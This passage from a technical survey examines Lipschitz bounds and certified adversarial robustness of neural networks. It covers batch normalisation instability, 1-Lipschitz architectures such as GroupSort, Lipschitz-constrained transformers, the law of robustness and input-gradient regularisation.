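The theorem is consistent with Szegedy and colleagues' product bound, which must cover every layer, including the normalisation layers. During training, batch normalisation divides each feature by its size across a batch, the group of inputs the network processes together. In Soleymani and colleagues' version, a feature of size 0.01 comes out with size 1, so the layer stretches it by a factor of 100, which a bound based only on the weight matrices leaves out.

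A batch of two inputs with two features each shows how the stretching builds up. Each feature is a pair of numbers, one for each input, which we can draw as an arrow. Suppose the arrows, u and v, have length 1 and point in almost the same direction.

1. A weight matrix that rotates by 30 degrees replaces the arrows with 0.87u + 0.5v and 0.87v − 0.5u.
2. In 0.87v − 0.5u, most of what u and v have in common cancels, which leaves an arrow of length about 0.37. The small difference between u and v doesn't cancel.
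3. Normalisation stretches this short arrow back to length 1 and enlarges the difference along with it. The angle between the two arrows ends up twice as large as before.

After 18 such layers the angle has grown about 260,000-fold, provided it is still small. But if u and v are exactly parallel, every combination of them is parallel too, so the angle stays at zero at any depth. Two almost identical batches, one with parallel arrows and one with a tiny angle between them, therefore end up far apart.

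The general proof uses the same effect. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns, so parallel arrows give a matrix of rank 1, and a tiny angle between them raises the rank to 2. Soleymani and colleagues start with a batch of less than full rank and a full-rank batch very close to it. Rotating and rescaling cannot raise the rank of the first batch. For the second, they show that some rotation at each layer spreads the columns more evenly in direction, by at least a fixed factor, until the spread is nearly even. The smallest singular value of the second batch is then above a fixed positive number, and every matrix of lower rank is at least that singular value away from the batch. The two outputs are therefore at least a fixed distance apart, even though the starting batches can be exponentially closer together as the network gets deeper.

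This instability can change a prediction. Soleymani and colleagues place a linear classifier halfway between the two outputs, which gives both batches a margin that doesn't shrink with depth. An exponentially small perturbation then moves one batch across the boundary.

It is less clear how much this matters for trained networks. The proof uses weights chosen to produce the effect, and in Soleymani and colleagues' simulation, randomly chosen pairs of nearby inputs showed no exponential growth. Random pairs are weak evidence about the worst case, but the result suggests that an attacker would have to perturb the input in a particular direction. The proof also perturbs a whole batch, which the network normalises using that batch's statistics. After training, a network normally uses stored statistics, so an attacker who changes one image cannot change the scaling. The stored scaling can still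 amplify a perturbation, since a network that divided a feature by 0.37 in training still does so afterwards.

Soleymani and colleagues looked for signs of the rank effect in practice by adding random noise to images. An image is itself a matrix of pixel values, and in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing pictures) and CIFAR-10, a few singular components hold most of its energy, so a typical image is close to a low-rank matrix. They compared four kinds of noise with the same total energy:

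- independent noise in every pixel, which raises the rank
- one random offset for each row
- one random offset for each column
- noise in the singular values alone, which keeps the image within its original row and column directions

On a 56-layer CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation, noise in the singular values damaged accuracy, confidence and margins much less than the other three kinds of noise did. Small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST behaved similarly. Soleymani and colleagues also compared these small networks with matched ones that had no batch normalisation. The normalised networks often stayed accurate under weak noise, then failed more abruptly as the noise grew.

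The pixel noise result fits the theory, but the row and column offsets fit it less well. The offsets also did considerable damage, yet they often left the image's measured rank unchanged or lowered it, so rank can't be the whole explanation. The theorem also concerns the rank of a batch of features, whereas the experiments measure the rank of single images. Random noise is also much weaker than an attack that searches for the worst direction.

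### From the global constant to the region near the data

A network's global Lipschitz constant can be large because of a steep region that no attacker can reach. Liang and Huang prove that, if images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a neural network can be correct everywhere within ε of every image and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant.

The proof uses the balls of radius ε around the images. Because the classes are more than 2ε apart, balls from different classes don't overlap, so a continuous function can take the value 1 on all the balls of class 1, the value 2 on all the balls of class 2, and so on. By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can match this function to within 0.1 on a closed and bounded region containing the balls. Rounding the network's output to the nearest whole number then gives the right class throughout every ball.

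Liang and Huang then add two regions outside the valid pixel range of 0 to 1. The network must output −1.1 on one region and 0.1 on the other, each to within 0.1, so the two outputs differ by at least 1. The gap between the regions can be as narrow as we like, so the slope across it has no upper limit.

In this construction, the steep region has pixel values of about 3, which no valid image can have. The argument would also work if the steep region were a narrow gap among valid images, as long as it stayed outside every ball. A large global constant is therefore no evidence that a network is fragile, although a constant that is small relative to the margin still proves that the prediction is safe.

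Liang and Huang also question whether global bounds achieve much in practice. They ran AutoAttack on a published CIFAR-10 network that uses Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP), a 2019 method from Li and colleagues that keeps the ℓ2 norm of every layer at or below 1. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the network's robust accuracy was 8.4%, while the best networks of the time reached 59.5%. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was only 72.2%.

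This attack allows far larger perturbations than such a network is designed to resist. Their ℓ2 length can reach 1.74, about twelve times the usual certified radius of 36/255.

The 8.4% result shows that an ℓ2 guarantee at small radii gives little protection against a large ℓ∞ attack. It doesn't show that the orthogonal layers failed at what they were designed to do, or that they made the network less robust. The ordinary networks in Liang and Huang's own experiments had a robust accuracy of about zero at the same radius, and the leading networks reached 59.5% through training methods aimed at ℓ∞ perturbations. Testing both kinds of network at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 would be more informative. But Liang and Huang fairly point out that BCOP also replaces the activation function and changes how the network computes its output, so any gain in robustness might not come from the smaller norms.

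### Are the classes far enough apart?

Liang and Huang's proof assumes that images of different classes are well separated. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this separation in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. For each training image and each test image, they found the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label.

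| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicate images with conflicting labels and some very noisy ones. In every dataset the smallest distance is more than twice the attack radius, so the balls around differently labelled images don't overlap. However, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 is easy to reach, because two images are that far apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 brightness levels out of 255, even if the rest are identical.

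Yang and colleagues then wrote down a classifier that is both accurate and smooth. Let r be half the smallest distance between two classes. The score of a class at input x is

−(distance from x to the nearest member of the class) / r

An image's score for its correct class is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so its score is −2 or lower, and the margin is at least 2. By the triangle inequality, moving x changes its distance to any class by at most the distance moved, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. Together with the margin, this gives an ℓ∞ certificate of at least r. For CIFAR-10, r is about 0.106, more than three times the usual attack radius.

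Yang and colleagues state their result in terms of local smoothness around the data, but their function is equally smooth everywhere because the triangle inequality holds for every pair of inputs. So in principle, a function can be both globally smooth and accurate on well-separated data.

Such a function is hard to find. The formula requires the distance to every image that could belong to a class, including images that nobody has collected. If we measure distances only to the training images, we get a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can be wrong on new images. A CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from every training image of a wrong class, but the nearest training image of the right class may be even further away. Yang and colleagues built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, as evidence that neural networks can represent such functions. They didn't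 find that the usual training methods produce such networks.

### How smooth are robust networks near the data?

Yang and colleagues also measured the local smoothness of trained networks. Around each test image, they searched for the input within the attack radius that gave the largest ratio

(ℓ1 change in the output) / (ℓ∞ change in the input)

and averaged this ratio over the images. The search took ten gradient steps, so the figures are estimates from below. They measured robust accuracy with a ten-step gradient attack as well, which is weaker than AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 results below are for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, or about 8/255, with accuracies in per cent.

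| Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.71 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.44 | 22.05 | 94.68 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74 | 21.32 | 28.53 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 85.11 | 39.58 | 20.67 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.23 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 28.01 |
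| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.05 |

Gradient regularisation penalises the input gradient at the training images, and locally linear regularisation penalises departures from linearity near those images. TRADES adds a penalty, weighted by β, on changes in the output under attack. Robust self-training mixes the losses on clean and perturbed images in a proportion set by λ.

The results broadly support the smoothness argument. The ordinarily trained network is by far the steepest and has no robustness, and the smoothest network is the most robust. Adversarial training reduced the local Lipschitz constant from about 426 to 26, but Liang and Huang found that it left the norms of the layers unchanged or increased them. Although these findings come from different networks, together they suggest that adversarial training makes a network smoother near the data without reducing the norms of its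 layers.

Among the smoother networks, the local Lipschitz constant is only loosely related to robust accuracy. Gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 have almost the same constant, but TRADES has twice the robust accuracy. Robust self-training gives a smaller constant than adversarial training but is less robust. On Restricted ImageNet, gradient regularisation has a constant of 887 and a robust accuracy of 62.14%, while TRADES with β = 1 has a constant of 2,145 and a robust accuracy of 79.90%. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues did not divide the constants by the margins, so a network with small scores looks smooth even if its margins are too small to protect it. Averaging over images can also hide the few steep places that an attacker would use.

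Robustness near the training images doesn't always extend to new ones. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attack on about 93% of the training images but only 43.51% of the test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised the robust test accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 from 48.58% to 52.32% and lowered its local Lipschitz constant from 13.05 to 8.13. It didn't help plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where robust test accuracy fell slightly to 43.07% and the constant rose to 31.59.

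The certificate needs only a local bound, but a global bound has a practical advantage because it holds around every image, including images the network has never seen. The margin at a new image may still be too small, but anyone can calculate it from the network's scores and compute the certificate. Training that encourages local smoothness around the training images does not guarantee smoothness elsewhere.

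### Optimisers and smoothness

The choice of optimiser can also affect robustness, even when training isn't designed to improve it. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained networks on seven datasets with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with the adaptive methods Adam and RMSProp. SGD uses one step size for all weights, whereas adaptive methods adjust the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. The three optimisers gave similar accuracy on unperturbed data, but the networks trained with SGD were more robust.

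Ma and colleagues explain this with a linear model. A network can ignore some spatial frequencies in natural images, mostly fine detail, without losing accuracy. In the model, one frequency is missing from the data, so the weight on it has no effect on the training loss. Plain gradient descent leaves that weight at its starting value because its gradient is zero. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, moves every pixel weight up or down by the same amount. This changes the direction of the step and puts some weight on the missing frequency, and nothing in the loss removes it.

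An attacker can use that frequency even though the data don't. For a linear model that fits the data perfectly under a squared-error loss, the expected loss under an ℓ2 attack of radius ε is

(ε²/2) · ‖w‖²

where w is the vector of weights, so any weight on the missing frequency makes the model less robust. In a test with three input values, the analysis predicted that sign descent would raise this loss by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.15, and the measured factor was 1.146.

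For neural networks, Ma and colleagues multiplied the layer bounds to get an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. They compared this bound with robust accuracy averaged over random noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks. Networks trained with SGD had the smallest bound and the highest robust accuracy on all seven datasets. On MNIST, the bound was 3.80 and robust accuracy was 77.97% with SGD, compared with 5.75 and 65.64% with Adam.

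However, the difference between two optimizers' bounds is a poor guide to the difference in their robustness. On CIFAR-100, the bounds were 40.41 for SGD, 41.87 for Adam and 41.71 for RMSProp, a spread of less than 4%, but SGD's robust accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, RMSProp's bound was 75% larger than Adam's (45.84 against 26.20), but its robust accuracy was only about 2 points lower. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the product bound isn't tight, so it may be a poor measure of the smoothness they want to compare.

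Smaller bounds and greater robustness occurred together when the optimiser changed, but this correlation can't show that the smaller bounds caused the robustness, because the optimiser also changes which frequencies the network relies on and may change its margins. If the bound were the cause, lowering it in some other way should help too. Liang and Huang came close to testing this by penalising layer norms directly. They found no reliable gain, although batch normalisation may have undone some of the effect. Margins could also explain part of the discrepancy, because Ma and colleagues report the bounds without dividing them by the margins.

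## What does a tight Lipschitz bound cost in accuracy and size?

A 1-Lipschitz function cannot follow a target that changes faster than its input. If the target rises from 0 to 10 while the input moves by 1, the function can rise by at most 1, so it must be wrong by at least 4.5 at one end. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, 2018) argued that classifiers have a similar problem, and that methods based on Lipschitz bounds "suffer from some representational limitations" that may keep them from working on harder tasks.

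### Classification needs only the boundary

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, replied that a classifier only has to put the decision boundary in the right place. Rescaling the scores makes any ordinary network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which have no pattern to learn, so the network has to memorise each image. Another of their networks learned a nearly fractal boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake.

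Rescaling leaves the certificates unchanged, but the signed distance function f gives better ones. Its value at x is the distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It is 1-Lipschitz, so when the sign of a single output gives the class, the certificate at x is |f(x)|, which for this function equals the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. So in a two-class problem, a Lipschitz bound of 1 does not in principle reduce accuracy. For any boundary, some 1-Lipschitz function makes the same predictions and certifies all the robustness that the boundary allows, but that function is difficult to learn.

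Béthune and colleagues prove that when an ordinary network's training loss approaches zero, its Lipschitz constant grows without limit, because two images with different labels stay a fixed distance apart while the difference between their scores keeps growing. If the constant is fixed at 1, the loss settings determine how the network uses its limited slope. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the loss's default temperature of 1. With a better setting, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, residual connections or dropout.

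Béthune and colleagues' temperature multiplies the scores, unlike the temperature t described earlier, which divides them. When their temperature is close to zero, the loss is almost a straight line in the margin, so training maximises the average certified radius, with wrong predictions counted as negative. Raising the temperature shifts the priority towards accuracy. Maximising the average radius can misclassify small groups of points. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line. Class A has 90% of its points at 0 and 10% at 2, and class B has 10% at 1 and 90% at 3. The 1-Lipschitz function with the highest average radius has a constant slope, and its average is 1.3. But wherever it crosses zero, it misclassifies at least one of the small groups. A function that classifies every point correctly has to change direction twice, and its average stays below 0.9. Béthune and colleagues prove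 that in extreme cases the function with the highest average is wrong almost half the time, even though the classes don't overlap.

Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, proved that a model of any architecture needs a Lipschitz constant above some minimum to reach a given average loss. For that loss, the minimum depends only on the loss function and the data distribution. They illustrated the trade-off with the task of predicting the colour of a checkerboard cell from a position on the board. With a Lipschitz bound of 0.01, the predicted probabilities can change by only about 0.014 across the board. Confidence rose as they relaxed the bound to 7 and then 100, and eventually levelled off.

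This result limits the loss but not the accuracy, because a classifier that gives the right colour a probability only slightly above one half still answers correctly. The theorem is therefore compatible with Béthune and colleagues' argument. The checkerboard also limits robustness regardless of smoothness, because any accurate classifier must change its answer within a short distance of a point near the edge of its cell.

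### Why bounded ReLU layers cannot represent |x|

Béthune and colleagues' argument is about functions, but some networks may be unable to represent the function we want. The signed distance function has slope 1 almost everywhere. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) showed that ReLU networks with bounded layers can't produce such a function unless it is linear, which would make the boundary flat. The theorem covers networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activation acts on each value separately, never decreases, and is 1-Lipschitz.

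We compute the gradient at the input by starting at the output and multiplying by each layer's derivative in turn. None of these multiplications can lengthen the gradient, so its length at the input can be 1 only if none of them shortens it. A ReLU that is off sets its component of the gradient to zero. So for the gradient to have length 1 at almost every input, every ReLU that affects the output must be on at almost every input, and a ReLU that is always on passes its input through unchanged.

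The simplest function that fails is the absolute value. An ordinary ReLU network computes it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x| by turning x into the pair (x, −x), applying ReLU to each, and adding the results. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is only 1. If we divide each layer by √2 to bring its norm down to 1, the network computes |x|/2.

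Huster and colleagues had already proved a limit of this kind for ℓ∞. They followed the slope of the output along a line through the input space and added the sizes of all its changes to its absolute values at the two far ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4. A ReLU cannot raise this total, so a network whose layer norms multiply to k has a total of at most 2k, and representing |x| requires k to be at least 2. For a sine wave, each full cycle adds 4 to the total, so k must grow by 2 per cycle while the true Lipschitz constant stays at 1. Their extension to ℓ2 uses an inequality between matrix norms that fails for some matrices, so Anil and colleagues' theorem is the safer basis for ℓ2.

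The ReLU network for |x| is 1-Lipschitz, but the product of its layer norms gives a larger bound. Huster and colleagues found that bounding two layers jointly gives the exact constant for |x| and better certificates on MNIST. However, the joint bound also becomes loose for functions that rise and fall many times.

Anil and colleagues instead changed the activation. GroupSort divides the values in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, called MaxMin, it replaces a pair (a, b) with the larger value followed by the smaller. Sorting only reorders the values, so the gradient keeps its full length. It computes |x| with layers of norm 1:

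1. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. MaxMin puts the larger value first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Anil and colleagues measured how much this helps by training networks on a task where the best 1-Lipschitz function, a cone with slope 1, scores 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
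|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sorting the whole layer works best here, but Anil and colleagues say it is often harder to train than MaxMin. The activations also differ on real images. On MNIST, with a Lipschitz limit of 10, ReLU networks reached a slope of only about 8 at the training images, while GroupSort networks came closer to the limit.

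Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set. Their proof bounds most layers in the ℓ∞ norm. They left open whether the result also holds when every layer has a bounded spectral norm, the usual design for ℓ2 certificates, though they had found no function that such networks failed to fit. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for a family of 1-Lipschitz residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input.

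### Further limits for ℓ∞

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the absolute values of each unit's weights may add up to at most 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved that this constraint is very restrictive for any activation that acts on each value separately. They studied inputs made of d pixels that are each 0 or 1. Any two different inputs are a distance of 1 apart in ℓ∞, so some 1-Lipschitz classifier can certify a radius of 1/2 at every input. But for at least one dataset whose labels depend only on how many pixels are 1, no network of this kind can certify a radius larger than 1/(2d).

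The logical OR shows where the limit comes from. Take a blank image, labelled "off", and d images with one pixel on, labelled "on".

1. Turning on a pixel changes a first-layer unit by at most the size of that pixel's weight. If we turn on each pixel in turn, starting from the blank image each time, the d changes add up to at most 1.
2. A 1-Lipschitz activation cannot enlarge any of these changes. A unit in the next layer combines them with weights that again add up to at most 1, so the total for each unit stays at or below 1 at every depth.
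3. The gap between the two final scores can therefore change by a total of at most 2. At least one of the d pixels changes it by 2/d or less.
4. That pixel has to move the gap from a margin of M for "off" to a margin of M for "on". So 2M is at most 2/d, and the ℓ∞ certificate, M/2, is at most 1/(2d).

For an image with 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, the limit is about 0.0006. These datasets are a worst case, since two real digits usually differ in many pixels. But MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, which Zhang and colleagues think helps explain why such networks do badly even on MNIST. They also proved that these networks cannot approximate the largest of d numbers between 0 and 1. At some input the error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d), hardly better than the worst error from always answering 1/2.

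Sorting removes this limit too, because the largest value is the first in the sorted list. But Zhang and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks, which compare only two values at a time, need a depth proportional to d for some such functions, while an ℓ∞-distance network needs two layers. Each unit in an ℓ∞-distance network computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a learned vector, so a single unit can respond fully to any one pixel. Zhang and colleagues combined the two ideas in SortNet, which gave better ℓ∞ certificates than earlier Lipschitz networks on several datasets. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it beat the best earlier result with 22 times less training time.

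### Transformers

A small example shows how steep a transformer's standard attention layers can become. Attention scores each pair of tokens (pieces of text, which the network represents as vectors) by multiplying them together, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average. Suppose three tokens are the single numbers −T, 0 and T, and all the layer's learned weights are 1. The middle token gives each token a weight of 1/3. If we move it slightly, its output changes at a rate of

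1/3 + 2T²/3

which is 67 for T = 10 and about 6,700 for T = 100. No single number bounds the rate for every T, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) used an attention layer that divides the scores by the vector dimension d instead of the usual √d. This layer is 1-Lipschitz if its inputs have size at most 1. They also removed layer normalisation, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, and limited the weight matrices after every training step.

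A network with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required relaxing the bound to 10²⁶⁴ and training on four times as many tokens. A bound that loose is useless for certifying robustness, since a margin of 10 would guarantee a radius of only about 10⁻²⁶³.

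The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the bound of 10²⁶⁴, so Newhouse and colleagues' results don't establish that accurate language models need large Lipschitz constants. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the network with that bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The results do show that multiplying bounds through many layers gives no useful guarantee unless the layer norms are kept close to 1, which cut accuracy by nearly half at this scale.

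The tradeoff was milder on an easier task. A transformer with two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its validation loss of 1.29 was better than the 1.47 of a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not be well tuned. They tested robustness to attack only on small fully connected networks for CIFAR-10. Of two with the same accuracy, about 45%, the one with a bound of 15.2 lost accuracy more slowly under attack than the one with a bound of 7,618.8.

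### The law of robustness

Even if an architecture can represent every 1-Lipschitz function, it may need a great many parameters to fit a given dataset smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant in terms of the network's size. Suppose we fit n independent training examples, each with d input values, using functions with p parameters and outputs between −1 and 1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

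1. The labels are noisy. Even someone who knew the best possible prediction for every input would have an average squared error of σ² > 0.
2. The parameters aren't enormous, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
3. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant L is almost constant on most inputs: the probability that it differs from its average by t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.

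Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy the third assumption. With high probability, every function in the class whose training error is at most σ² − ε then has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

ε · √(nd/p)

To get its error below σ², a function must fit part of the noise in the labels. But a smooth function is almost constant on these inputs, so it can match random noise only by chance. For one fixed function, the probability of fitting enough of the noise falls roughly as exp(−ε²nd/L²), ignoring constants. A class with p parameters contains about exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent. One of them is likely to fit enough of the noise only if p is at least about ε²nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

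CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. For a network with p = 1 million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 12.4. It falls to 1 when the network has about 154 million parameters, far more than the 50,000 or so that fitting the labels alone should take. Many readers have taken this to explain why robust networks need to be so large.

These figures are only a guide to scaling. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) states the constants explicitly, including a division by 512 that reduces the 12.4 to 0.024 before we multiply by ε. For 95% confidence with 50,000 examples, its version of the theorem also requires ε to be at least 0.69, and ε can't exceed σ². A typical label error rate in popular datasets is 3.3%. If two-class labels were wrong at random at that rate, σ² would be only about 0.13, so the theorem as proved does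 not apply to CIFAR-10 with realistic label noise.

We can also infer little from the law about attacks on a trained network. It bounds the global Lipschitz constant from below, but a large global constant doesn't imply that adversarial examples exist near real images. The law doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise. It also gives only a necessary condition, so adding parameters makes a smooth fit possible but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

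Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the third assumption and required only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Their lower bound is of order ε√(n/p), without the factor of √d. The inputs could all lie along one line, for instance, where a smooth function can still vary a lot from one input to the next. Under this bound, a smooth fit to CIFAR-10 might need only about 50,000 parameters instead of 154 million. Wu and colleagues note that networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, which agrees with their bound.

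They also proved a bound of order εn^(1/d) for functions with any number of parameters, and concluded that too much data can hurt robustness. They suggest that training on less data may help when the dataset is very large for its dimension. The bound gives no reason to discard images from CIFAR-10, where n^(1/d) is 1.0035 and raising it to 2 would take 2³⁰⁷² images.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation, that is, whether a network that resists attack on its training data also does so on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up the question with a short argument. Let ρ be the attack radius. An attack moves the output of an L-Lipschitz function by at most Lρ, so if the ordinary training error is σ² − ε, the training error under attack is at most

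(√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)²

On new data the error is at least σ², with or without an attack, because the noise is unpredictable. For example, if σ² is 0.25, the training error is 0.09 and Lρ is 0.1, then the error under attack is at most 0.16 on the training data and at least 0.25 on new data. A smooth function that has fitted noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is.

From this gap, More and colleagues derive a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), as in Wu and colleagues' second bound. For functions with a small error, the bound also depends on ρ. Their preprint connects the two problems in theory, but a bound of this order is as weak for CIFAR-10 as before. The bound also concerns squared error, so it does not predict how many images an attacker could get misclassified.

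### How much data robust classification needs

Huster and colleagues thought in 2018 that networks with Lipschitz bounds mainly suffered from underfitting, because their ReLU networks had similar certificates on training and new images, and more capacity didn't help much. Prach and Lampert instead found overfitting in 1-Lipschitz networks that use MaxMin. When they trained a fully connected network for 3,000 epochs with a large-margin loss, it certified almost every CIFAR-10 training image at an ℓ2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. Its certified accuracy on test images was much worse. So these networks have enough capacity to fit the existing training set robustly, though they might need more for a larger one.

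Prach and Lampert explain the gap by constructing a problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn but a robust one is almost impossible. Each input has many large features, each randomly +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. The sign of the tiny feature gives the label, and so does an arbitrary rule applied to the large features.

A classifier that uses the tiny feature is always right on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can erase that feature with a tiny perturbation. A robust classifier must instead use the rule that links the large features to the label. Because the rule is arbitrary, a method can learn it only from examples of every combination of those features. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and any method can only guess on the rest. Averaged over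 all possible rules, robust accuracy stays below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for every rule.

Natural images are less extreme, but CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. The remaining components carry a lot of information about the class, but a small perturbation can overwrite much of it.

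The first 16 components contain about 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them reached only 43% test accuracy. When Prach and Lampert kept these 16 and the weak components after the 512th, an ordinary network reached 86%, while robust test accuracy was only 35%. The components in between, which are strong enough to survive an attack, seem to matter a lot for robust classification.

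If that is right, robust networks should benefit from more data, and they do. Each time Prach and Lampert doubled the number of CIFAR-10 training images, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by about five points. More computation helped much less. A convolutional network and a fully connected one reached similar certified accuracy after long training, although convolutions usually give a large advantage on images.

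Prach and Lampert also tested whether the special layers of 1-Lipschitz networks were the cause. They built one architecture and trained it with different losses. It reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy with another, but they found no way to get robust fitting and good generalisation at the same time.

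## How far does penalising the input gradient at the training points go?

A simpler way to make a network smooth is to keep its architecture and penalise the input gradient at each training image. This works with any differentiable network, but it gives no certificate, because it limits the slope only at the training points. The cosine example shows that small gradients at those points aren't enough in general, but experiments with the penalty can show whether they are enough in practice.

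### Deriving the penalty

Write g for the loss gradient at a training image x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly linear:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ

An attacker with radius ε picks the δ that makes g·δ largest, and by the definition of the dual norm this largest value is ε‖g‖\*. So

largest loss within ε of x ≈ loss(x) + ε‖g‖\*

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proposed training directly on an objective that penalises the input gradient. The norm in the penalty has to match the attack, so ℓ2 attacks require the ℓ2 norm of the gradient and ℓ∞ attacks require the ℓ1 norm.

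They also showed that, to first order, the penalty is equivalent to a simple form of adversarial training. If training averages the loss on the original images with the loss on copies perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, the result is about loss(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁, which is the same penalty at half strength.

Many papers square the norm instead. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive this version by letting the attacker use a perturbation of any size but charging ‖δ‖²/(2c) for it. If the loss is linear, the attacker's best net gain is

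max over δ of [ g·δ − ‖δ‖²/(2c) ] = (c/2)‖g‖\*²

The squared penalty pushes hardest on the images where the loss is steepest and barely touches those where it is already flat.

Both versions rely on the linear approximation, which can fail well inside the attack radius, as it does in the cosine example. The penalty can also fall without any gain in robustness if the network merely becomes more confident, because that shrinks the loss gradient. Nor does penalising the gradient at the training points limit the slope around a new image. Finlay and Oberman used sampling to estimate a safe radius for each test image. For one CIFAR-10 network, the estimates implied an error rate of at most 19.40% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but attacks produced an error rate of 24.92%.

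### Computing it

Training needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights, and the penalty is itself built from a derivative. Double backpropagation handles this in four steps:

1. Run the network forwards to get the loss.
2. Run backpropagation to the input to get g, and keep a record of the calculation.
3. Compute the norm of g and add the penalty to the loss.
4. Run backpropagation through everything so far, including step 2, to get the derivative with respect to the weights.

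Suppose a model has one weight w and the loss ½(wx − y)². Step 2 computes the input gradient g = w(wx − y), and step 4 differentiates g with respect to w to get 2wx − y. With x = 1, y = 1 and w = 3, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is 2, and a penalty of 0.1 · |g| adds 0.5 to it.

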